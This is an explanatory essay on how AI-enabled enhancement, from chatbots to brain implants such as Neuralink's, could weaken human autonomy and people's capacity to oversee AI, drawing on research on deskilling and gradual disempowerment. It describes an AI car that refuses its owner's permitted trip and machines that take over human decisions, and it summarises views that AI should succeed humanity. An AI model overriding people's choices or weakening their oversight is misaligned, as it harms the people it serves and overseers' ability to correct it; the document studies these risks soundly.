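# How AI-enabled human enhancement could erode autonomy and the capacity to oversee machines

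## What is AI-enabled enhancement, and what do autonomy and oversight require?

AI-enabled human enhancement is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to raise a person's abilities above the normal human range, or to add abilities that people normally lack. Examples include implants that let a paralysed person steer a computer by thought and powered limbs that respond to their wearer. People also use the term loosely for chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people now consult every week. The older debate about enhancement dealt mostly with drugs, surgery and genes. AI adds a new difficulty because, unlike a drug, an AI system often recommends what its user should do next.

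Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and that doing so is desirable. AI safety researchers look for ways to keep powerful AI systems from causing serious harm, and many of their plans rely on people to watch those systems and stop them when necessary. The two groups overlap, and opinion is divided within each. Some members expect enhanced people to keep better control of machines, and a few propose that humans merge with AI for that reason. Others fear that people who rely on AI will gradually stop governing themselves and will no longer notice when a machine has gone wrong. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a surprising amount of it is about what "enhancement," "autonomy" and "oversight" mean.

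### Enhancements, tools and augmentation

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) count a technology as a human enhancement if it improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond what people consider normal, or if it gives the person a capability that unenhanced humans do not have. A pure therapy, which restores or maintains health, does neither. But they do not draw a sharp line between therapy and enhancement. A COVID-19 vaccine is both, because it protects health by giving the body an immunity that humans do not ordinarily have. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by thought is also both, because it serves a medical purpose by restoring normal use of a computer, but does so through an ability that nobody has naturally.

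Erler and Müller distinguish an enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from a mere tool, which only helps to bring about a result. Their example of a mere tool is a calculator, which therefore falls outside the definition of enhancement. A person with a calculator gets a long multiplication right every time, but her own arithmetic doesn't improve. Without the calculator, she is no better at arithmetic than before, and may be slightly worse if she has stopped practising.

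By that test, a chatbot is usually a tool as well. When it drafts a lawyer's letter, it does work the lawyer would otherwise have done, just as a calculator does the multiplying. Still, the letter and the decisions that follow from it may be better. Erler and Müller propose a wider category, intellectual augmentation, to cover such cases. They define it as any use of technology that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person's own functioning. The category includes enhancements of the mind as well as calculators and chatbots.

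Two hypothetical implants show how close augmentation and enhancement can be. One stimulates the brain to improve its owner's concentration. The other only detects when her attention has drifted and sounds an alert. Erler and Müller count both as augmentation. The stimulating implant alters how her brain works, and it is an enhancement in the full sense if it lifts her attention above the normal range. The alerting implant prompts her to refocus, roughly as a nudge from a colleague would.

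The distinction matters because the dangers differ. Erler and Müller conclude that aids which leave a person's functioning unchanged raise more concern that her abilities will waste away, while aids that alter her functioning are more likely to threaten her freedom from unwanted interference with her brain. They also allow that the boundary may not hold. According to the extended mind thesis, which the philosopher Andy Clark helped originate, an outside object can become part of someone's mind if it is reliably available, its owner more or less automatically endorses the information it supplies, and that information is easy to access. A chatbot on a phone could meet those conditions. The thesis is controversial, though, and for most purposes we can keep the ordinary view that a chatbot is a tool.

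### The three parts of autonomy

Autonomy is the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with more than 100 expert contributors, divides autonomy into three parts. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are her own, not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency means that she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out her choices. Competence covers understanding, planning and self-regulation, and supports the other two.

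A driver who follows a navigation app could lose authenticity, agency or competence while keeping the other two. If the app's maker takes money from a coffee chain and the app sends her past its branches until she sincerely believes she likes that road best, she has lost some authenticity. She can read a map and is free to turn off, but a business deal she had no part in shaped her preference. If she drives a delivery van and her employer docks her pay whenever she leaves the app's route, she lacks agency, even though she would rather go by the river and knows the way. If the app is honest and she may go wherever she likes, but after ten years of following it she cannot find her mother's street when her phone dies, she has lost competence, although the wish to visit is her own and nobody is stopping her.

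These parts of autonomy are only partly separate. Someone who understands none of her options can hardly endorse one of them, so a large enough loss of competence will damage the other parts. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for human-AI interaction, which makes any effect on it hard to measure. A claim that a technology "erodes autonomy" should therefore specify which part, since the same app could strengthen a stranger's agency on her first day in a city and weaken a resident's competence over ten years.

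### What an overseer needs

Oversight capacity is people's ability to understand what an AI system does, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. It differs from autonomy, since a painter who never uses a computer may govern her own life well but be unable to oversee a bank's lending software.

A hospital pharmacist who reviews the drug doses that an AI system proposes has to understand the system well enough to know, for instance, that it takes kidney function from the last blood test, which may be a week old. She needs attention and her own knowledge of doses to notice the wrong dose among the many right ones. She also needs the power to intervene, which means a way to hold the prescription, enough time to do it, and a manager who will not punish her for the delay. Finally, she has to judge independently of the system. If she checks a doubtful dose by asking the same system again,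 or if years of reading its proposals have taught her to expect the doses it proposes, she will approve its mistakes too.

Meeting one of these conditions well does not make up for lacking another. A pharmacist who sees every error but has no way to hold a prescription cannot stop those errors from reaching patients.

Independence is the condition that close integration with AI strains most. Clark's requirements for counting an object as part of one's mind include endorsing what it supplies almost automatically, which an overseer must not do. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of people writing with a chatbot's help, in which its suggestions shifted both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions. A reviewer influenced in this way may find this loss of independence hard to notice, because her views still seem to be her own.

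None of this need show up as poor work. A person can become more productive and at the same time a worse overseer, and some invented numbers make it clear how. An insurance examiner working alone settles 20 claims a day and gets 85% of them right. Her company then gives her an AI system whose proposed decisions are right 95% of the time, and she now reviews 100 a day. Assume that she never spoils a correct proposal, and call the share of wrong proposals that she catches *c*. The share of claims settled correctly is then

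0.95 + 0.05 × *c*

In her first weeks she is alert and catches 80% of the errors, so the office gets 99% of claims right. A year later, after thousands of approvals, she catches 20%, and the office gets 96% right. She still handles five times as many claims as she did before she used the system, with about a quarter of the error rate, so her manager has good reason to be pleased. But she is only a quarter as effective at catching the system's errors as she was in her first weeks.

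The harm appears when the system gets worse. Suppose a faulty update cuts its accuracy to 80%. The office's accuracy would still be 96% with the alert examiner, but would fall to 84% with the inattentive one, slightly below what she achieved without the machine.

Productivity measures cover the combined performance of the person and the machine across all cases, but oversight depends on how the person does when the machine fails. As the machine improves, those cases become rarer, so she gets less practice at catching errors and her employer gets less evidence of whether she still can. The numbers above are also based on her own skill staying constant, which may be optimistic. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' unaided detection of tumours fell by about 6% after some months of work with AI. But *c* need not fall, since she could spend the time she saves on checking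 more carefully, and an aid that warned her when she was tired might even raise it. Only experiments can show how people actually behave.

### Four kinds of enhancement

AI assistants are by far the most widespread kind, though most are augmentation rather than enhancement in Erler and Müller's sense. They include chatbots, phone assistants such as Siri, software that helps doctors diagnose patients, and "robo-advisers" that plan a client's investments. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. The share of American workers who use AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025.

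A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer, and most current BCIs only read brain activity. Invasive BCIs use surgically implanted electrodes. Non-invasive ones record from outside the skull, often with electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. Bone and skin weaken those signals, as Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) explains, so most companies in the field have put electrodes inside the skull. Both kinds need AI algorithms to turn noisy recordings into commands or scores. Erler and Müller describe an EEG headband made by BrainCo that gives teachers data on their pupils' attention. Some Chinese schools tried it, which caused considerable controversy.

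Other devices have write access, meaning they can change brain activity as well as record it. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which tracks 31 companies, lists among their products adaptive deep brain stimulators, which adjust their electrical pulses to the activity they record, and implants for the retina and the visual cortex. A newcomer, Coherence Neuro, is developing a coin-sized implant to detect brain tumours and slow their growth with mild pulses. According to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026), surgeons in Melbourne placed it in three patients for about 30 minutes each as a first safety test, and a second group of seven will test both recording and stimulation. In the permanent version, doctors could adjust the stimulation remotely or let the device adjust it automatically. Although the implant is plainly a therapy,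 in automatic mode it would alter a patient's brain without anyone approving each change first, so devices like it matter to the argument about autonomy even before healthy people use them.

The remaining kind, bodily aids, includes powered exoskeletons, robotic arms, prostheses, and extra wearable limbs. Li, Withana and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Beyond Human* and mention disabled workers who each controlled several robotic avatars in a café, as well as a design program that lets non-experts prototype wearable robotic limbs. They also ask whether an AI-powered exoskeleton is helping its wearer or taking control when it moves before she intends it to. The kinds combine easily. For example, a brain implant that drives a robotic arm is both an interface and a bodily aid, with AI interpreting the signals between the two.

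### What exists in late 2026, and for whom

Almost anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, but very few people have received implanted BCIs. Infobae's October report on ultrasound interfaces put the worldwide total in clinical trials at about a hundred.

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best known of the companies involved. The first person to receive its implant was Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident. In *The Merge*, the journalist Vance describes the operation on 28 January 2024. A surgeon removed a disc of skull, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Arbaugh had previously operated a screen with a stick in his mouth. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Vance writes of AI "fused right into his brain", but this overstates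 what the device does. The electrodes record signals, and software translates them into cursor movements.

The company has since expanded its trials to Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a dossier that an enthusiast site compiles from the company's announcements, lists separate American studies of a robotic arm and of restored speech, along with Neuralink's main claimed results. An able-bodied person using a mouse conveys about 8 to 10 bits of information per second. Neuralink says that several participants have reached that range, that one passed 10 in his first week, and that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. It also says that it has recorded no serious adverse event caused by the device, although some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain retracted and the company changed its procedure afterwards.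 If the developer's figures are accurate, these people have regained roughly the normal speed of a hand on a mouse, so the enhancement is almost entirely in not having to move a hand rather than in speed.

AI contributes a growing share of that performance. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports on a company post of 1 October 2026 about models that Neuralink trained on participants' recordings so that the system doesn't have to learn each task from scratch. In one experiment, engineers moved a model from one participant to another with 99% of its parameters frozen, and it still outperformed the second person's existing decoder. One user said that with the new control, the cursor "just glided where I wanted it to go."

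On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study on which a maker can base a request to sell a device. Dent (2026) also reported this in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. The trial, LINK, is for people with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. Neuralink reports more than 30 participants to date, up from 21 in January. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, cautions that the FDA has approved the trial but not the implant, that Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or for how long, and that the device does not cure paralysis or restore natural movement, sensation or speech.

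Merge Labs is at a much earlier stage. OpenAI announced on 15 January 2026 that it was joining the start-up's first large funding round. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* cites a Bloomberg figure of $252 million for the total raised and reports that the size of OpenAI's share is unknown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. On its hiring page, Merge Labs says its long-term mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, with interfaces that connect to neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. Dohler's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs* cites a *WIRED* report that the company intends to use ultrasound both to read brain activity and to modulate it, which would give its device write access. Infobae's report on ultrasound describes tests by Forest Neurotech, the non-profit from which part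 of the Merge Labs team came, that detected brain signals linked to hearing in patients with head injuries. Merge Labs has not said publicly which medical or commercial uses it has in mind.

The plans for healthy users are far bolder than these results. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI presents BCIs as a natural way for "anyone" to interact with AI and expects AI software to interpret the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. Contrary Research, an investor's research arm, writes that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* gives 2030 as the latest date for the first implants in healthy people. That date deserves little weight because the same article says Neuralink's planned vision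 implant has an FDA approval, while Tesla Mag's dossier lists no approved Neuralink device.

In September 2026 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has long predicted that humans and machines will merge, became an adviser to Subsense (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a headset would use to read or stimulate neurons. At the event where it introduced Kurzweil, the company displayed a non-working mock-up of the headset (International Business Times, *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*). A healthy person who wants a brain interface now can buy a consumer EEG headset, but Erler and Müller note that researchers have questioned how reliably such headsets measure brain activity.

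## What do transhumanist and AI safety writers expect from enhancement?

Kurzweil's hope of joining people to machines comes from transhumanism, a movement that also produced some of the earliest warnings about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998, published a paper on existential risks in 2002. He defined these as dangers that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential. As a transhumanist, he counted it as a catastrophe if humanity survived but never got the chance to become posthuman. He also described a slower danger, since taken up by writers on AI, in which "our core values are eroded by evolutionary development."

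Eliezer Yudkowsky also moved from transhumanism to AI safety. As a teenager in the 1990s he joined the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that it would probably be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became one of the first organisations to work on AI safety.

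The dispute over enhancement began among people who mostly liked the idea, and many still do. Yudkowsky wants to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superhuman AI, while Musk, Altman and Kurzweil favour some form of merging with AI. They disagree about whether enhanced people would govern themselves better, and whether that would be enough to keep them in charge of machines.

### The argument that enhancement increases autonomy

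The older objection that enhancement threatens autonomy concerned genes. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas feared that parents who selected a child's traits would commit the child to a life somebody else had chosen. Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu replied in *Autonomy and Enhancement* (2013) that some enhancements would make a person more autonomous.

Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is. On a view that goes back to Harry Frankfurt, it requires that a person's desires match her wishes about what to desire, so a smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes falls short. Other philosophers ask whether a person understands her options and thinks independently, or whether her choices fit a plan for her whole life. Schaefer and colleagues focus on reasoning, which is valuable on all of these theories, rather than choosing between them. By reasoning they mean drawing valid inferences, understanding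 the facts, and examining claims critically, including one's own.

If reasoning contributes to autonomy on nearly every theory of autonomy, an enhancement that improves reasoning will usually increase autonomy. A smoker who wants to quit has to notice that her desires conflict before she can do anything about it, and nobody can plan a life without weighing consequences. Brainwashing, manipulation and deception violate autonomy by getting around a person's reasoning, so a better reasoner should be harder to control.

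The argument extends naturally to memory and self-control. A woman who remembers how her last three business partners treated her, or who can refuse a drink she would regret, seems better able to live as she intends. But Schaefer and colleagues leave self-control out of their main case because its connection with autonomy depends on more controversial theories.

The argument is strongest for enhancements that improve a person's own reasoning, and much weaker for chatbots. Schaefer and colleagues themselves hold that people have a better claim to their ideas when they engage with a problem directly than when they rely on the perspective of others. A chatbot that reasons well for someone may improve her decision but leave her less engaged with the problem. Even if her ability to reason improves, her autonomy won't gain much if she seldom uses that ability because the machine's answer is quicker.

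This conclusion also doesn't fully address what AI safety writers worry about. The philosophers Niklas Juth and Neil Levy had earlier held that an autonomous person must be able to carry out her goals. Schaefer and colleagues reject that requirement because the mainstream theories don't include it. Their argument therefore supports gains in authenticity and competence, but it hardly addresses agency, the ability and freedom to act. Someone who reasons superbly can still lack agency if nobody has to listen to her.

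### The right to change one's own body

*Morphological Freedom* (Sandberg, 2013) argues that people have a right to enhancements that would be good for them, a claim that doesn't follow from the benefit alone. Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who has also worked on existential risk with Bostrom at Oxford, first made the argument in a 2001 talk.

Sandberg begins with the rights to live and to seek happiness. People have different ideas of happiness, and even those who share a goal disagree about how to reach it, so they need the freedom to try their own way. That freedom is worth little to someone whose body others can coerce, so people also need a right to their own bodies. If someone's happiness depends on changing her body, whether by dyeing her hair or changing her sex, she must also have a right to change it. Sandberg calls this right morphological freedom and extends it to the brain,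 since forbidding someone to alter her brain would deny her states of mind she could otherwise reach.

The right is a negative one, so nobody may stop Sandberg from turning his skin green, but nobody has to help him. It also forbids anyone to force a change on another person, and he considers this protection perhaps the most compelling reason to recognise the right. He imagines a health official who would save money by making disabled people accept cures, although many of them have come to see their disability as part of who they are.

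Sandberg limits his case to informed, consenting adults and sets aside deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as a difficult borderline case. Devices that can alter brain activity could make these changes a much more important issue. If an implant alters what its owner wants, her later satisfaction with it is poor evidence that she would have agreed to the change.

### Technoprogressives, optimists and successors

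Sandberg expects falling prices to spread enhancements from the rich to everyone else. James Hughes, a sociologist who ran the World Transhumanist Association in the 2000s, gives government a larger role. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that democratic states should make enhancements safe and available to all, while leaving people in control of their own bodies. People who share this view call themselves technoprogressives. They fear unequal access and private power more than enhancement itself, and they look to politics to deal with those two problems.

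Ben Goertzel is more optimistic about AI. He helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He was once director of research at Yudkowsky's institute, but in 2010 he publicly rejected its belief, which he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who built AGI without first proving it safe would very likely destroy humanity. Goertzel thought researchers would learn more about safety by building and studying early versions. But he has also discussed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more capable than people that would hold back dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. This would make people safer, but it might not make them freer.

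Some writers don't think humans need to stay in control. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would eventually leave their parents behind. More recently, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by reward), has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist the change. On this view, an enhancement that kept people in charge might only delay a good outcome.

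### Enfeeblement

Most AI safety research is about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, spends most of *Human Compatible* (2019) on that problem. Near the end, he describes a danger that would remain even if alignment were solved. He calls it enfeeblement, in which humanity gradually loses the ability to run its own affairs because it has delegated them to machines.

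Russell argues that once machines can hold the knowledge and do the work, people lose the practical reason to spend years learning. Until now, every generation has had to teach the next how to grow food, set bones and run a court, because the knowledge would otherwise have died with the people who had it. He estimates that this has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. That teaching might end within a few generations, leaving people who understand too little of their own civilisation to take back control of it. Russell compares this to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people depend entirely on a machine that nobody knows how to repair.

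A machine that understood people's long-term interests might sometimes decline to help, as a parent eventually makes a child tie her own shoelaces. Russell suspects people would demand more obliging machines, so he thinks the remedy has to be largely cultural, with people learning to value ability and independence over convenience.

People may be more motivated to keep learning than Russell expects, at least when they enjoy the skill. Millions still study chess, although computers have beaten the best human players for decades. But it's hard to imagine many people checking drug doses or reviewing insurance claims for fun, so the skills that oversight needs may be among the first to disappear once nobody has to learn them.

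### Losing influence without losing ability

People could also keep all their skills but lose their influence because nobody needs those skills any more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. Even dictators need soldiers, who sometimes refuse to shoot.

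AI could remove that dependence by doing the same work better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. This could happen without any machine rebelling, because a firm that insists on human decisions loses ground to a competitor that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. The obvious remedies can also make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

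In the milder version of this future, people grow richer but have a smaller share of influence. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

Enhancement might prevent the first step of the mechanism. If a person working with AI remained more useful than the AI alone, firms and states would still need people, and much of the argument would fail. Kulveit and colleagues leave this open. One of their research questions is how to tell AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence.

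Remaining useful may not be enough for people to keep their influence, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI, raises the possibility that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working without it, while producing work that expresses values the people would not have expressed on their own. Everyone in such a team might have a job and a vote on what it does, but they would still have less influence than they appeared to.

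Loss of influence and loss of ability can reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms have less reason to train people for a task they expect to automate, so a skill may start to vanish before the machine is ready. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive and so delegate more. With less practice, people become less capable, until they can no longer contest what the machines decide and the loss becomes permanent. The claim of permanence needs more support than the other steps, because if people could relearn the relevant skills in a few years, their loss of control might be temporary.

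### Krook's well-meaning machine

Kulveit's mechanism works through a conflict between the interests of institutions and those of people. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) removes that conflict by imagining an AGI that acts in everyone's best interests, and argues that people would still lose their autonomy.

His argument rests on four assumptions. People can decide freely, and nothing could compensate them for losing that capacity. AI will become smarter than people at many tasks. As it does, people will hand it more and more of their decisions, until deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. Institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

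Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone it considers unable to manage their own affairs. Under one, Britney Spears's father controlled her money, work and daily schedule for 13 years, although she was still touring the world. Krook also expects deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. The longer people leave their decisions to an AGI, the harder it would be to resume making them.

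Krook takes seriously the argument that better decisions are worth having. He cites an analysis of insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, which might suggest that people should stop driving. In response, he imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the weather is dangerous. The car may be right about the roads, but it can't work out from the odds of a crash how much the party matters to her.

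The first assumption is the hardest to accept, and Krook's moral argument depends mostly on it. Krook defends it by pointing out that American slave owners described their slaves as happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass was correcting a falsehood about how slaves felt, so we can't infer from his answer what to think of someone who really is content and chose to depend on a machine, which is the case Krook needs. Spears isn't an exact parallel either, because she told a judge she wanted the arrangement to end.

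*Who's in Charge?* suggests a narrower test, which treats deference as harmless in itself and judges it by its effects, such as whether it leaves a person with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't authentically hers. By that standard, taking a machine's advice about a tax form need not reduce a person's autonomy, but letting it decide whom she should marry might, even if the marriage turned out well.

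### Replies from critics

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that people in Krook's and Kulveit's scenarios put up remarkably little resistance. In their accounts, he argues, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and hardly anything pushes the other way. Historically, workers have resisted much more. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for rules about AI. Jedlička also expects countries with different laws and politics to adopt AI at different speeds, so he doubts that disempowerment would be as global and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues predict.

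This objection is stronger against Krook, who says little about resistance except that people seem eager to trade liberty for convenience. Kulveit and colleagues answer it better, arguing that countries that held back would lose out to competitors and that automated police could stop a revolt before it began. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived direct impact. His examples give good reason to doubt that people would slide quietly into dependence, but they don't show that resistance would succeed.

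Other critics question whether handing decisions to AI would be so bad. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, argues that humans are often selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might handle difficult problems much better. It could even increase people's effective control over their situation. In that case, the post argues, refusing to hand decisions over would be a grave mistake.

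One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a partial answer in the discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. If several small states in an arms race each got an AGI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten one another. The co-author wasn't certain which would happen, and thought it depended mainly on whether collective problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. The same question applies to enhancement. If such problems get harder, making each person a better reasoner won't protect humanity as a whole.

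### Where the disagreements lie

Individual choice seems safest when one person's mistakes don't affect others. Sandberg argues that a government's bad decision harms a whole society, while an individual's mostly harms herself, so deeply personal choices should belong to individuals. This was a reasonable view of surgery and drugs in 2001. It fits AI assistants less well, because millions of people may use the same system, and a single faulty update could mislead them all at once. Competition also connects people's choices. A lawyer who lets AI do her thinking, even for good reasons, makes it harder for other lawyers to keep doing their own. Yet collective control has the danger Sandberg describes, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that giving the state more power over AI could leave citizens more dependent on the state.

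The two groups also disagree, both internally and with each other, about what has to survive. Krook wants people to go on directing their own lives. Yudkowsky cares more about human values than human biology, and has argued that a future without a detailed inheritance from those values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. Sutton and Moravec could welcome a world of machine minds. Bostrom has imagined a civilisation that keeps growing after consciousness has disappeared, which he calls a "Disneyland with no children." Evidence about implants or chatbots can't resolve this disagreement, because two people could agree on every fact about a society of machines descended from human minds and still disagree about whether it was a triumph or an extinction.

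How much enhancement can help depends partly on timing. A child born in 2027 after genetic selection for intelligence would be 13 in 2040. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, sees a 40% chance that humanity will gradually cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to its extinction. That is one researcher's guess, but if his dates are even roughly right, most biological enhancements will arrive too late. Krook cites a March 2025 estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. METR, the research group behind that estimate, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). If progress slows and AI takes another 50 years to overtake people at most work, enhancement has a far better chance of keeping up.

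Then there is the question of whether a lost skill matters if the tool is always there. Few people mourn the ability to do long division, and on the extended mind thesis a sufficiently reliable tool may count as part of its owner's mind anyway. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a way to see what could go wrong. It measures a person's disempowerment, *D*, as

*D* = *V*(alone) − *V*(advised)

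Here *V*(alone) is what she could have achieved without the adviser when she started, and *V*(advised) is what she can expect to achieve now as she responds to its advice. Both are judged by her original goals. As an invented example, suppose a shopkeeper would score 60 alone and 80 with an AI adviser. *D* is then −20, so she has gained. If years later the adviser has begun steering her towards its maker's products and her score has fallen to 50, *D* is 10, and she is worse off than if she had never used it.

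But by then she may have forgotten how to run the shop without help and would score 30 on her own. The adviser still makes her 20 points better off than she would now be without it, so she has a good reason to keep it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* acknowledges as a limitation that its formula always compares her with the person she was at the start, even though unaided skill declines with disuse. That comparison is still useful because it shows that she has lost something.

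An overseer has even less reason to be reassured by a tool that is always available, because she needs her own skill when the tool is wrong.

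## Does working with AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

People have always handed mental tasks to tools or to one another, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Few people worry that writing a shopping list will weaken their memory. AI raises a greater concern because it can take over most of a skilled job, including the parts from which people used to learn the skill.

Only a test without the AI can show whether people have lost a skill or failed to learn it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their scores with AI consistently overstated how well they later did without it. When working alone again, those who had asked the AI for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers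 may have asked more often.

### Losing a skill and never gaining one

An experienced doctor can lose a skill by not using it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this as the easiest kind of deskilling to detect, because the doctor's present results can be compared with her earlier ones. The remedy is also simple in principle, since she can start practising the skill again.

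A trainee who works with AI from her first day may never acquire the skills needed to check it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this "never-skilling." It is harder to spot than the loss of a skill because she has no earlier score to compare against, and her work with the AI may look excellent throughout.

Never-skilling also threatens the supply of future overseers. Suppose a hospital has 20 radiologists who learned to read scans before AI arrived. One retires each year, and the hospital replaces her with someone who trained entirely with AI and cannot read a scan alone. After five years, 15 of the 20 can still read scans alone, so the others can usually ask a colleague. After 20 years, none of them can, and nobody is left to teach the skill, even though no individual doctor has lost any ability. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools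 in Imaging Reporting* raises this concern about ultrasound, where trainees might never become skilled enough to recognise the AI's mistakes. It also notes that there is no direct evidence yet of deskilling among sonographers.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill from working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

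Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. The comparison included 1,443 colonoscopies by 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 in their career.

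Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After the clinics introduced it, the doctors found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%) on days when they worked without it.

Before: 226 / 795 = 28.4%

After: 145 / 648 = 22.4%

Absolute fall: 28.4 − 22.4 = 6.0 percentage points

Relative fall: 6.0 / 28.4 = 21%

The widely quoted 6% is a fall in percentage points. The doctors had found adenomas in about 28 of every 100 patients and later found them in about 22, so the rate fell by about a fifth. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports this as "a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy," and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure, a drop of about 6%. Both make the result sound milder than it was. The true size of the fall is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval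 runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

When the doctors in the study used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was more than on days without it but less than before the AI was introduced. The decrease from the rate before AI was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between the patients. Still, the clinics saw no clear improvement with AI that would offset the decline in what doctors found without it.

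AI may not have caused the fall, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the fall remained. It was harder to account for Poland's suspension of its national screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried because they were busier, but the researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

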